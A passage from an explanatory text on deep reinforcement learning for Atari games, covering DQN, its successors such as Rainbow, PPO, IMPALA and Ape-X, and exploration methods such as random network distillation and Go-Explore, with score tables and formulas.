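### Reward clipping

A step in *Pong* can earn one point, while a step in another game can earn hundreds. Larger errors move the weights further, so a learning rate that suits *Pong* could make the updates far too large in the other game. To make the same settings work in every game, Mnih and colleagues changed all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 during training, and left zero rewards unchanged. The test scores use the games' original points.

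Clipping discards the size of each reward. If one enemy is worth 500 points and another 10, the agent has no reason to prefer the first, and it will choose two 10-point enemies over one 500-point enemy. It learns to maximise roughly how often it scores rather than how much. This makes no difference in *Pong*, where every point counts the same, but it is why Toromanoff and colleagues' agent learned to avoid strikes in *Bowling*.

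The 2015 version also clipped the error to between −1 and 1 when updating the weights, so an error of five points has no more influence than an error of one point. It treated losing a life as the end of an episode, which gives the agent a clear signal to avoid dying because the target for the fatal step then includes no future reward.

### Seven games in 2013

Mnih and colleagues first tested DQN on seven games, training a separate network on each for 10 million frames. That is about 46 hours of play if they were counting emulator frames, or nearly eight days if they were counting only the frames that the agent saw. The network design and the settings were the same throughout, apart from the shorter frame skip in *Space Invaders*. These are the average scores, next to the better of the two earlier learning agents that used hand-designed features:

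| Game | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat these learners on all seven games, and the human expert on *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*. The paper reports the best result on only six games because the evolved HyperNEAT networks did better on *Space Invaders*. Using a hand-built object detector, HyperNEAT scored 1,720 in its best episode of that game, against 1,075 for DQN's best.

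On *Q\*bert* and *Seaquest*, DQN scored about a tenth as many points as the human player, or fewer. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to the need for strategies that extend over long periods, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows the network's value estimates during one short clip of *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back once the enemy had gone. This suggests, though from a single clip, that the network had learned to associate the sight of an enemy with future points.

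Training also looked stable. The average score jumped up and down between tests, but the average predicted Q-value rose smoothly and no run diverged. This smooth rise is only weak evidence of good play, because the predictions can be too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues later found that the 2015 version of DQN overestimated its Q-values to some degree in all 49 games they examined.

### Forty-nine games in 2015

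The *Nature* study extended the test to 49 games and trained for much longer. Each network trained on 200 million frames. The agent made a decision every four frames and updated the network every four decisions, for a total of 50 million decisions and 12.5 million updates. Training took about a week per game on one graphics processor. The agent played at random for the first 50,000 frames to put some experience into the memory. After training, the team took the version that had scored best and tested it over 30 episodes. Machado notes that they trained only once on each game.

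DQN beat the earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. Google Research also reports that it exceeded 75% of the human tester's level on more than half of them. In the scores that van Hasselt and colleagues reprint, it did so on 29 games. It reached 100% on only 23, slightly less than half of the 49, so Plaat overstates the result by describing all 29 as "better than human-level play".

In *Breakout*, the agent learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. Google Research calls this "surprisingly far-sighted". The strategy needs no explicit plan, because once the network has learned that a ball behind the wall brings a rapid series of rewards, updates toward the Bellman target raise the estimated value of the shots that open the tunnel.

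The scores were much higher than in 2013 on several games. *Q\*bert* rose from 1,952 to 10,596, for example, and *Space Invaders* from 581 to 1,976. But the network was larger, training was longer and the target network was new, so the comparison can't show which change raised the scores.

An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each one contributes, is more informative. Parr reproduces one for replay and the target network from slides by David Silver, one of DQN's creators:

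| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

These figures don't match the main results (the full *Breakout* agent scored 401 there), so they are useful only for comparison with one another. Replay alone raised scores much more than the target network alone on every game except *Seaquest*. Using both gave the highest score on all five games, by a wide margin on *Seaquest* and *River Raid*. With neither, the *Breakout* agent was barely better than random play, even though it had the same kind of network reading the same images, so a deep network was not enough by itself. However, the table covers only five games and includes no measure of the variation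 between runs.

DQN learned almost nothing useful on some games. These were its five lowest results:

| Game | DQN | Human | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0% |
| Private Eye | 1,788 | 69,571 | 2.5% |
| Gravitar | 307 | 2,672 | 5.4% |
| Frostbite | 328 | 4,335 | 6.2% |
| Asteroids | 1,629 | 13,157 | 7.3% |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to make a long series of correct moves before the first reward. An agent that starts with random moves almost never gets there, so nearly every training target combines a reward of zero with the agent's own uninformed estimates. Replay can't help, because the memory contains no successes. DQN also did badly on *Asteroids*, which gives points for each rock the player shoots, so rare rewards don't explain all its failures.

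### One procedure, many networks

The 2015 study produced 49 networks, each trained from random weights on a single game. Plaat notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. The *Breakout* network doesn't have enough outputs for a game that uses all 18 actions. The image processing, hidden-layer design, replay memory and settings were the same for every game. A researcher could apply this learning procedure to a new game without designing features or retuning anything, and on most of the 49 games it learned to play better than any earlier learning method had.

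This was new, and Google Research called the result "a general purpose learning agent". The description fits the training procedure but not the trained networks. After 38 days' worth of *Breakout*, the agent had to learn *Pong* from scratch, although both games require hitting a moving ball with a paddle.

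## Better value estimates, policy learning and parallel play

DQN had several faults. For example, it overestimated Q-values and replayed uninformative steps as often as informative ones. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers, mostly at DeepMind, fixed these faults one at a time and then combined the fixes in an agent called Rainbow. Others trained the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values, or ran hundreds of copies of a game at once.

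### Overestimated values

DQN's target uses the highest Q-value in the next situation. When the estimates contain errors, the highest one is likely to be too high, so the target is biased upwards even if the estimates are right on average. Van Hasselt and colleagues calculated that if all m actions have the same true value and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is a third with two actions and almost 0.9 with 18. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier situations.

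Overestimation does no harm if all Q-values rise equally, because the ranking of the actions stays the same. In practice some rise more than others, and the agent then chooses the wrong actions.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, selects the next action with one set of weights and evaluates it with another. Double DQN selects with the main network (weights θ) and evaluates with the target network (weights θ⁻), which DQN already has:

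y = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

Here argmax means "the action with the highest value". Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 5, and the networks disagree about them:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Main network | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Target network | 4.9 | 5.3 |

DQN uses the target network's highest value, 5.3. Double DQN selects left because the main network gives it a higher value, then uses the target network's value for left, 4.9. If the two networks' errors are unrelated, that value is as likely to be too low as too high.

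In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, DQN's scores dropped when its value estimates rose sharply during training, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. Across 49 games, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, even though van Hasselt and colleagues kept the settings chosen for DQN. Scores fell in some games, such as *Centipede*, which dropped from 63% to 21%.

The errors of Double DQN's two networks are still related, because the target network is an old copy of the main one. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) report in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN therefore still overestimates action values. Their method trains two Q-functions, as the 2010 method did. It reduced the overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

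### Choosing what to replay

DQN draws records from its memory uniformly at random, so it replays a rare success no more often than any one of the thousands of failures around it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, illustrate the problem with a row of n situations in which one wrong action ends the episode and only the far end gives a reward. An agent choosing between two actions at random reaches the reward on average once in 2ⁿ attempts, or once in 65,536 for a row of 16.

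Their remedy is to replay a record more often if the network's estimate for it was far from the target. The probability of drawing record i is

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where pᵢ is the size of the last error on that record, plus a small constant so that no record drops out entirely. With α = 0 every record is equally likely. With α = 0.6, the value they used for this version, a record with an error of 1 comes up about six times as often as one with an error of 0.05.

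Always replaying the record with the largest error would be simpler but would work badly. The program updates a record's error only when it replays it, so it might never replay a record with a small initial error again. It would also keep replaying records with unpredictable rewards, even when the network had nothing left to learn from them.

Prioritising also distorts the averages, because the network trains on surprising outcomes more often than they happen. The program compensates by shrinking the updates from records it draws often, and it strengthens this correction as training proceeds.

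With human starts, prioritised replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% on 49 games. Adding it to a tuned Double DQN raised the median score from 111% to 128% on 57 games. The combined agent matched Double DQN's best scores after 38% of the usual training.

### Shared values and faster credit

In the racing game *Enduro*, steering matters when there is a car just ahead and hardly matters on an empty road. DQN nevertheless has to learn a separate Q-value for every action in every situation. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the last part of the network into two streams. One estimates the value of the situation, V(s), and the other estimates each action's advantage, A(s, a), which is how much better or worse the action is than the situation's value. The network combines them as

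Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all actions)

Without the last term, the network could add any constant to V and subtract it from every A without changing the Q-values, so the two streams would have no fixed meaning. An update to V shifts the Q-values of every action at once, so the agent learns about actions it did not take. In a small maze with five actions, the dueling network learned no faster than an ordinary one, but it learned faster when Wang and colleagues added actions that did nothing, bringing the total to 10 or 20.

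Multi-step returns speed up the spread of rewards to earlier moves. The target adds up n actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ maxₐ′ Q(sₙ, a′; θ⁻)

Here sₙ is the situation n steps later. In the four-square corridor, the first successful walk raised the value of square 2 to 0.5 and left square 1 at zero. With n = 2, the same walk also raises the value of square 1 to 0.45.

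The drawback is that the n rewards depend on the actions the agent took at the time. If the record is old, those actions came from a worse policy, so the target is too low for the current one, and a larger n increases this error.

### Distributions and learned noise

A Q-value is an average, so it doesn't show how much the return varies. If a risky jump earns ten points half the time and nothing otherwise, while waiting always earns five, both actions have a Q-value of five. Distributional learning estimates the probability of each possible return instead.

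The first such agent for Atari, C51, has 51 fixed returns z₁ to z₅₁. In Rainbow's version they run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4, and the network gives each one a probability for every action. The target is the distribution for the best next action, shrunk by the discount and shifted by the reward:

return r + γzᵢ with probability pᵢ(s′, a\*; θ⁻), for i = 1 to 51

where a\* is the action with the highest average return. The shifted returns rarely land on the fixed ones, so the program divides each probability between the two nearest. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, a return of 4 becomes 4.96, and 60% of its probability goes to 4.8 and 40% to 5.2. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards this target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

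C51 reached a median of 178%. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced it, first reported a mean of 1,010% and later corrected it to 701%. The difference came entirely from *Atlantis*, where test games had run past the usual 30-minute limit.

It is less clear why distributional reinforcement learning helps, because the agent still picks the action with the highest average return. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found the experimental evidence hard to dispute but the theory comparatively scarce. One suggestion is that a whole distribution is a more stable target for a neural network than a single number.

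The ε-greedy rule makes random moves equally often in familiar and unfamiliar situations. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) replaces it with random noise added to the network's weights, and training adjusts the strength of the noise for each weight. The noise changes the Q-values, which sometimes changes the chosen action. The network can learn to suppress the noise faster in some situations than in others, so exploration can continue in some parts of a game after it has faded in others.

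### Rainbow

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, put all six repairs into one agent and trained it on 57 games, with the same settings for each. Its multi-step returns covered three steps, which gave better final results than one or five. These are the median scores:

| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
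| Double DQN with prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling network | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

DQN's median is lower here than the 93.5% above partly because the set of games is different. Some figures come from earlier papers and others from new runs, so small gaps mean little. The gap between DQN and Rainbow is large, though both trained on the usual 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. Rainbow needed only 7 million frames, about 32 hours of play, to match DQN's final median.

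Hessel and colleagues removed the improvements one at a time to see which mattered. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns caused the largest drops in median score, and the full agent beat both reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning was the next most important. Removing it made no difference for the first 40 million frames, but then the reduced agent fell behind. Noisy networks helped overall, with large gains on some games and small losses on others.

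Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning from Rainbow barely changed the median score. Rainbow's return distribution stops at 10, and actual returns were often higher, so the agent tended to underestimate them. Hessel and colleagues suspected that this limit already counteracted the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct. The ablation measures what each component adds to the other five, which can be much less than what it adds to DQN, so it does not show that overestimation was harmless in DQN.

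### Learning the policy directly

All of these agents learn Q-values and derive their policy from them. An actor-critic agent learns a policy, the actor, that gives a probability for each action, and also a value estimate, the critic, that helps to train the actor. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the actor's weights:

g = E[∇θ log πθ(a | s) · A(s, a)]

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction of change in the parameters θ that makes that action more likely. The advantage A is positive if the action turned out better than the critic predicted and negative if it turned out worse. If the critic predicts a return of 10, a return of 12 makes the action more likely and a return of 8 makes it less likely. Without the critic, the update would use the return itself, and both outcomes would make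 the action more likely. The better action would still become more likely than the others over enough attempts, but the updates would be much noisier.

The basic method needs data from the current policy, so it can't use a memory of old steps. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which instead got varied data by running 16 copies of the agent at once on one ordinary processor, each in its own game. Each copy played a few steps, calculated an update and applied it to a shared network without waiting for the others. Because the copies were at different points in the game, successive updates were less alike. A small bonus for keeping the policy random discouraged it from settling on one action too early.

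After four days on 16 processor cores, A3C had a median score of 116.6% with human starts. Double DQN had reached 110.9% and prioritised DQN 127.6%, each after eight days on a graphics processor. A3C beat the earlier agents on the mean, which is the basis for the paper's claim to have surpassed the state of the art. The same parallel set-up also kept three value-based methods, including Q-learning, stable without replay. Its main drawback is the amount of data it needs, because the agent uses each step only once. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) states that agents such as A3C could need as many as a billion frames for one task, or more than six months of play.

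Reusing a batch of steps for several updates would save data, but the policy can change so much after the first few that the batch no longer describes its behaviour. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits how much the policy gains from such changes. It maximises

L = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

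where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The "clip" function keeps ρ between the two limits, and ε, typically 0.2, has nothing to do with random exploration here.

Suppose an action had a probability of 0.20 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.24 makes ρ 1.2 and the objective 2.4. Raising it further to 0.30 leaves the objective at 2.4, so there is no gain from going past 0.24. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has risen to 0.30, the minimum is the unclipped value of −3, so lowering the probability still improves the objective.

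On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that 0 was random play and 1 the best result, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on policy changes. Schulman and colleagues also compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a version of A3C whose copies update together, and ACER, an actor-critic agent that uses replay. PPO was simple to program and learned quickly. It had the highest average score over the whole of training on 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER. But over the last 100 episodes, ACER scored highest on 28 games and PPO on 19.

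### Correcting for stale data

IMPALA separates playing from learning. Many actors play the game and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network on a graphics processor. With 500 processor cores, the system handled 250,000 frames a second on 3D tasks, enough to process 200 million frames in about 13 minutes. But the learner may update the policy several times after an actor copies it and before that actor's experience arrives.

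Espeholt and colleagues correct for this with a method called V-trace. If the actor followed policy μ and the learner now has policy π, the value target for the first situation x₀ in a sequence of n steps is

v₀ = V(x₀) + Σₜ γᵗ(c₀c₁ … cₜ₋₁)ρₜ[rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)], for t = 0 to n − 1

The expression in square brackets is the difference between what happened at step t and what the critic predicted. Both ρₜ and cₜ are the ratio π(aₜ | xₜ)/μ(aₜ | xₜ), each capped at a chosen maximum. If the actor took an action with probability 0.5 and the learner's policy now gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.2 and the difference at that step gets a fifth of its full weight. The product of the c terms also reduces the weight of later steps, since the current policy would probably not have reached them.

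The caps stop a few large ratios from dominating the update. The cap on ρ affects which policy's value the critic ends up learning, while the cap on c affects only how fast it learns. If the two policies are the same and the caps are at least 1, the formula becomes an ordinary multi-step return.

### Hundreds of actors and a longer memory

*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) applied the same division of labour to Q-learning. Its agent, Ape-X, had 360 actors that filled one shared replay memory and a single learner that trained on samples from it. Ape-X used double Q-learning, a dueling network, multi-step returns and prioritised replay, but not distributional learning or noisy networks. Each actor explored by choosing random moves at its own fixed rate, ε, which ranged across actors from 40% to less than 0.1%.

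In Ape-X, the actors produced about 12,500 steps a second and the learner processed about 9,700. Ape-X therefore replays each step less than once on average, compared with eight times in DQN, so choosing the right steps matters much more. The actors calculate the priorities of new steps. If every new step started with the highest priority, as in the original prioritised replay method, the learner would train almost entirely on the newest steps.

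Ape-X reached a median of 434% with no-op starts, almost twice Rainbow's 223%, and took five days instead of ten. It also used 22.8 billion frames per game, 114 times as many as Rainbow and equivalent to about 12 years of play. The comparison therefore shows how much a large supply of data can help, not that Ape-X learns more from each frame. On six games, scores also rose as Horgan and colleagues increased the number of actors from 8 to 256 while keeping the number of network updates the same, so fresher and more varied experience helped even without more training.

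DQN's input covers only about a fifth of a second, and Ape-X did not extend it. In 2019, Steven Kapturowski and colleagues introduced R2D2, which added a recurrent layer that carries an internal state from one step to the next and can retain information about things that have left the screen. They reported that R2D2 exceeded the human reference score on 52 of 57 games.

A recurrent layer makes replay harder, because the network needs the right internal state before it can learn from a step in the middle of a game. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for such agents, explains that R2D2 stores sequences of steps together with the internal state at the time. That state came from an older version of the network, so it may be out of date. The program therefore runs the current network over the first part of the sequence without learning from it, to give the state time to adjust.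 This stage is called burn-in. A later agent of this type, in *Return-based Scaling* (2021), used the first 20 steps of each 80-step sequence for burn-in.

R2D2 trained on about the same scale as Ape-X. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) describes a smaller version that trained on about 200 million frames, roughly a hundredth of the original's total. The original therefore used around 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play, for each game.

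### Which parts are still in use

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview, still treats Rainbow's ablations as evidence that prioritised replay and multi-step returns matter most. But *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi et al., 2026) describes the success of prioritised replay as limited, and reports that most methods that learn from old data still use DQN's original approach of sampling at random from the most recent million steps. The two views are compatible, because Rainbow's ablation tested one agent on one set of games, while Panahi and colleagues describe the whole field, including robot control. Multi-step returns are common in practice, but usually span no more than 3 or 5 steps.

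The million-step memory may be much larger than necessary. Panahi and colleagues keep a small memory of recent steps and compress older steps into longer jumps, each storing the total reward over n steps. They matched the performance of a full-sized memory on 12 Atari games with 10 to 50 times less storage.

The multi-step jumps stored in memory have to form a chain, with each one starting where the last ended. If the memory contains only isolated steps, the network uses its value estimate for each next state as a target but may never train on that state, so errors in the estimate go uncorrected. In a test on a simulated pinball task, values learned from isolated steps diverged, while those learned from chained jumps settled close to the true returns. Multi-step returns therefore also let a small memory cover a long stretch of play while still training the network on the states whose values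 it uses as targets.

Replay is not essential for stable learning. A3C, PPO and IMPALA use neither a replay memory nor a target network, but they run many games in parallel and need more frames. Panahi and colleagues also cite two methods from 2024 that learn from a single stream of experience without a replay memory. Replay memories and target networks are still widely used in Q-learning, however. The agent of Nagarajan and colleagues has both, and it had to make fewer updates per step and copy the target network less often to train its two Q-functions stably.

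## Exploration and delayed reward in the hardest Atari games

Replay, better value estimates and hundreds of actors help an agent learn from the rewards it finds. They help much less when random play hardly ever earns a reward, as in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, or when the reward comes long after the moves that earned it, as in *Skiing* and *Solaris*. According to Badia and colleagues, these were the four games on which deep reinforcement learning had consistently failed before their Agent57.

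### Why random play fails

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a maze of traps and locked doors, with 24 rooms on each of three levels. The first reward is for picking up a key in the first room. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting it as a product:

P(key) = P(down ladder 1) × P(down rope) × P(down ladder 2) × P(jump over skull) × P(up ladder 3)

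If each of the five stages succeeded one time in ten, the whole route would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. If the next reward needed another five stages like these, random play would reach it once in ten billion attempts. The chance of picking ten particular actions in a row from 18 choices is 1 in 18¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.6 trillion, and ten decisions take less than a second of play. Many different sequences lead to the key, so the real odds are better. Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps, or roughly nine hours of play.

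So agents can sometimes reach the first key. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out that even a random agent gets out of the first room every few million steps, and that large-scale agents without any special exploration method average about 2,500 points. Getting further means completing many such routes in a row. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) observe in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* that standing still is also not penalised here, whereas in *Pong* or *Breakout* it soon loses points or ends the game.

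*Pitfall* is even harder because it has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019, *Go-Explore*). Agents encountered only negative rewards, so they learned to stand still or pace near the start, which was the right policy given their experience. Ordinary agents scored zero or less even after as many as 22 billion frames.

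### Why Skiing and Solaris are different

In *Skiing*, the player skis downhill through a series of gates. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate. Even a random player gets this reward in every game, so it is easy to find, but it is hard to work out which of the many moves made it better or worse. This problem is known as credit assignment.

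Discounting makes this harder. With DQN's γ of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 1,000 steps after a missed gate has almost no weight when the agent misses it, while with γ = 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its weight. But a return over so many steps depends on more chance events, so the agent needs more data to estimate it. Badia and colleagues found that R2D2, the recurrent agent from 2019, beat the human reference on *Skiing* with γ = 0.9999, but that this setting made it very unstable across the full set of games.

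They put *Solaris* in the same group, although Burda and colleagues list it among the games that are hard to explore. Some evidence supports the first grouping. When Badia and colleagues trained the recurrent layer on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80, *Solaris* improved more than any other game in their test set.

### Rewarding unfamiliar screens

One remedy for rare rewards is to pay the agent for reaching something new. The agent then trains on

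r = e + βi

where e is the game's own reward, i is a bonus for novelty and β sets the strength of the bonus, as *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) explains. Researchers still judge the agent on the game's score alone.

In a small maze, the program could count the visits N to each square and pay a bonus proportional to 1/√N. In an Atari game, the exact same screen rarely comes up twice, so the counts would tell the agent almost nothing. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their program trains a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If these were simple frequencies, with N visits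 out of n, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a screen that made up 2 of the last 100, ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 3/101, or about 0.0297, so the formula returns 2. A density model has the advantage of also giving some probability to unseen screens that resemble familiar ones. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.005 after 100 visits.

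Adding this bonus to a version of Double DQN let the agent reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames. Without it, the agent left most of the level unexplored. The best of five runs consistently scored 6,600, but Burda and colleagues list 3,700 as the best earlier average. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) extended this approach by using a neural network as the density model.

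Another way to measure novelty is by prediction error, since a network usually predicts badly in situations unlike those it trained on. But if the task is to predict the next screen, an agent rewarded for bad predictions could keep earning the bonus by watching a television showing random static, which it can never learn to predict. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced, avoids it by changing what the network has to predict. The program creates a target network f with random weights and never trains it. A second network f̂, with weights θ, learns to reproduce the target's output for each screen x that the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining error:

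i(x) = ‖f̂(x; θ) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary but always the same for a given screen, so randomness does not keep the error high. The error falls as the agent sees more screens like x. In principle the second network could learn to copy the target perfectly, and then even new screens would earn no bonus. This did not happen in a test on images of handwritten digits, where the error stayed high for digits that were rare in training.

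Burda and colleagues also let the novelty rewards continue past the end of a game. Otherwise dying would cost the agent all future novelty, and it would avoid risky jumps into unknown rooms. They tested with sticky actions and compared RND with the same PPO agent without a bonus, and with one whose bonus came from predicting features of the next screen:

| Game | PPO, no bonus | Next-screen prediction | RND | Human |
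|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

The next-screen agent encountered a form of the noisy-TV problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It moved back and forth between two rooms because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would cross the boundary.

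RND beat the human reference on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations, but it finished the first level only occasionally, by luck. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door and then disappears. To finish, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate points for opening easier doors. The agent rarely did this because the novelty bonus was too small to make up for those points. Once it had collected the rewards it had learned to get, it often jumped back and forth over a skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach.

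### Starting from a human's game

If the first reward is too far from the start of the game, the agent can start closer to it. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 emulator states per game from a person's play of *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, and started each training episode from a randomly chosen one. Some of these checkpoints were close enough to a reward for random moves to reach it. Scores improved substantially, but the test games also started from the checkpoints, so the results don't show that the agent could play from the beginning.

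Salimans and Chen used a single demonstration and worked backwards through it, first starting the agent just before the end. Once at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched the demonstrator's score for the remaining part, the program moved the starting point a little earlier. This continued until the agent was playing from the beginning, with only a short new stretch to learn at each stage. In a row of n situations where one wrong action ends the episode, this reduces the work from about 2ⁿ to about n², or from 65,536 to 256 for a row of 16.

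After 50 billion frames, Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, slightly more than the demonstration's 71,500. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which they had not known about. But they made the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and they trained the agent only once. With sticky actions, its average score fell to about 10,000. The method also worked much less well on *Pitfall*.

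### Go-Explore

Go-Explore produces its own demonstrations. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that novelty bonuses fail for two reasons, the first of which they call detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, and then explores all of the eastern one. The way back to the unexplored half now leads through familiar squares that no longer earn a bonus, and the agent may have forgotten the route.

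The second is derailment. Agents usually explore by adding random moves to what they already know, which can stop them from returning to a promising place. An agent that makes 10% of its moves at random will complete a 100-step route without a random move only about once in 38,000 attempts.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe the full method. It keeps an archive of the situations it has visited, grouped into cells. To find a screen's cell, the program shrinks the image to a tiny greyscale picture, so that similar screens share a cell. An early version used 11 × 8 pixels and a handful of shades. The program then repeats these steps:

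1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved emulator state, without any exploration on the way.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

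This phase needs no neural network. Its product is a list of moves that works only if the emulator responds in exactly the same way each time, as with the Brute. A second phase therefore trains a network to play the game reliably. It uses a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method, with sticky actions switched on and routes from ten exploration runs as demonstrations. These are average scores for the trained networks, with sticky actions:

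| Game | Best earlier result | Go-Explore | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 95,756 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −3,660 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 19,671 | 12,326 |

Go-Explore beat the human reference on all 11 games that went through both phases. Ecoffet and colleagues ran only the exploration phase on the other 44 games, because earlier agents could already play them and the second phase required a lot of computation. Exploration found routes that scored above the human reference on all 44, but it only stored these routes and did not train an agent to play the games.

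Another version defined cells by the player's position and room, plus the level and keys held in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Small hand-written detectors read this information from the screen, but the final network received only pixels. This version raised the average score to 102,571 on *Pitfall*, where the maximum is 112,000, and to 1,731,645 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

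Restoring emulator states gives the agent an advantage that neither human players nor the agents it is compared with have. It removes much of the difficulty, because the agent never has to learn how to get back to a distant room while it explores. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that researchers usually train robots in simulators, which can also restore states, and that the final policy only needs to work without this help. This is a good defence of the method as engineering, but a weaker defence of comparing it with agents that had to play every game from the start.

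A better answer is a version of Go-Explore that never restores a state. It uses PPO to train a network to reach a chosen cell by following the best known route one cell at a time, with random disturbances throughout training. It averaged 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 20,093 on *Pitfall*, far above the human reference on both. Exploring with the network also discovered over four times as many cells as taking random actions. Go-Explore can therefore work without restoring states, but this version still used the hand-written detectors. With the same detectors, the restoring version scored about 18 and 5 times as high on the two games respectively, though the scores of the version without restoring were still rising when training stopped.

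### Novelty within a game and over a lifetime

A lifetime novelty bonus fades as the agent becomes familiar with the game, even if the agent still has to pass through familiar rooms to reach new ones. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore combined it with a second novelty bonus that resets at the start of every game. A room visited in earlier games earns the full within-game bonus again on the agent's first visit in the next game.

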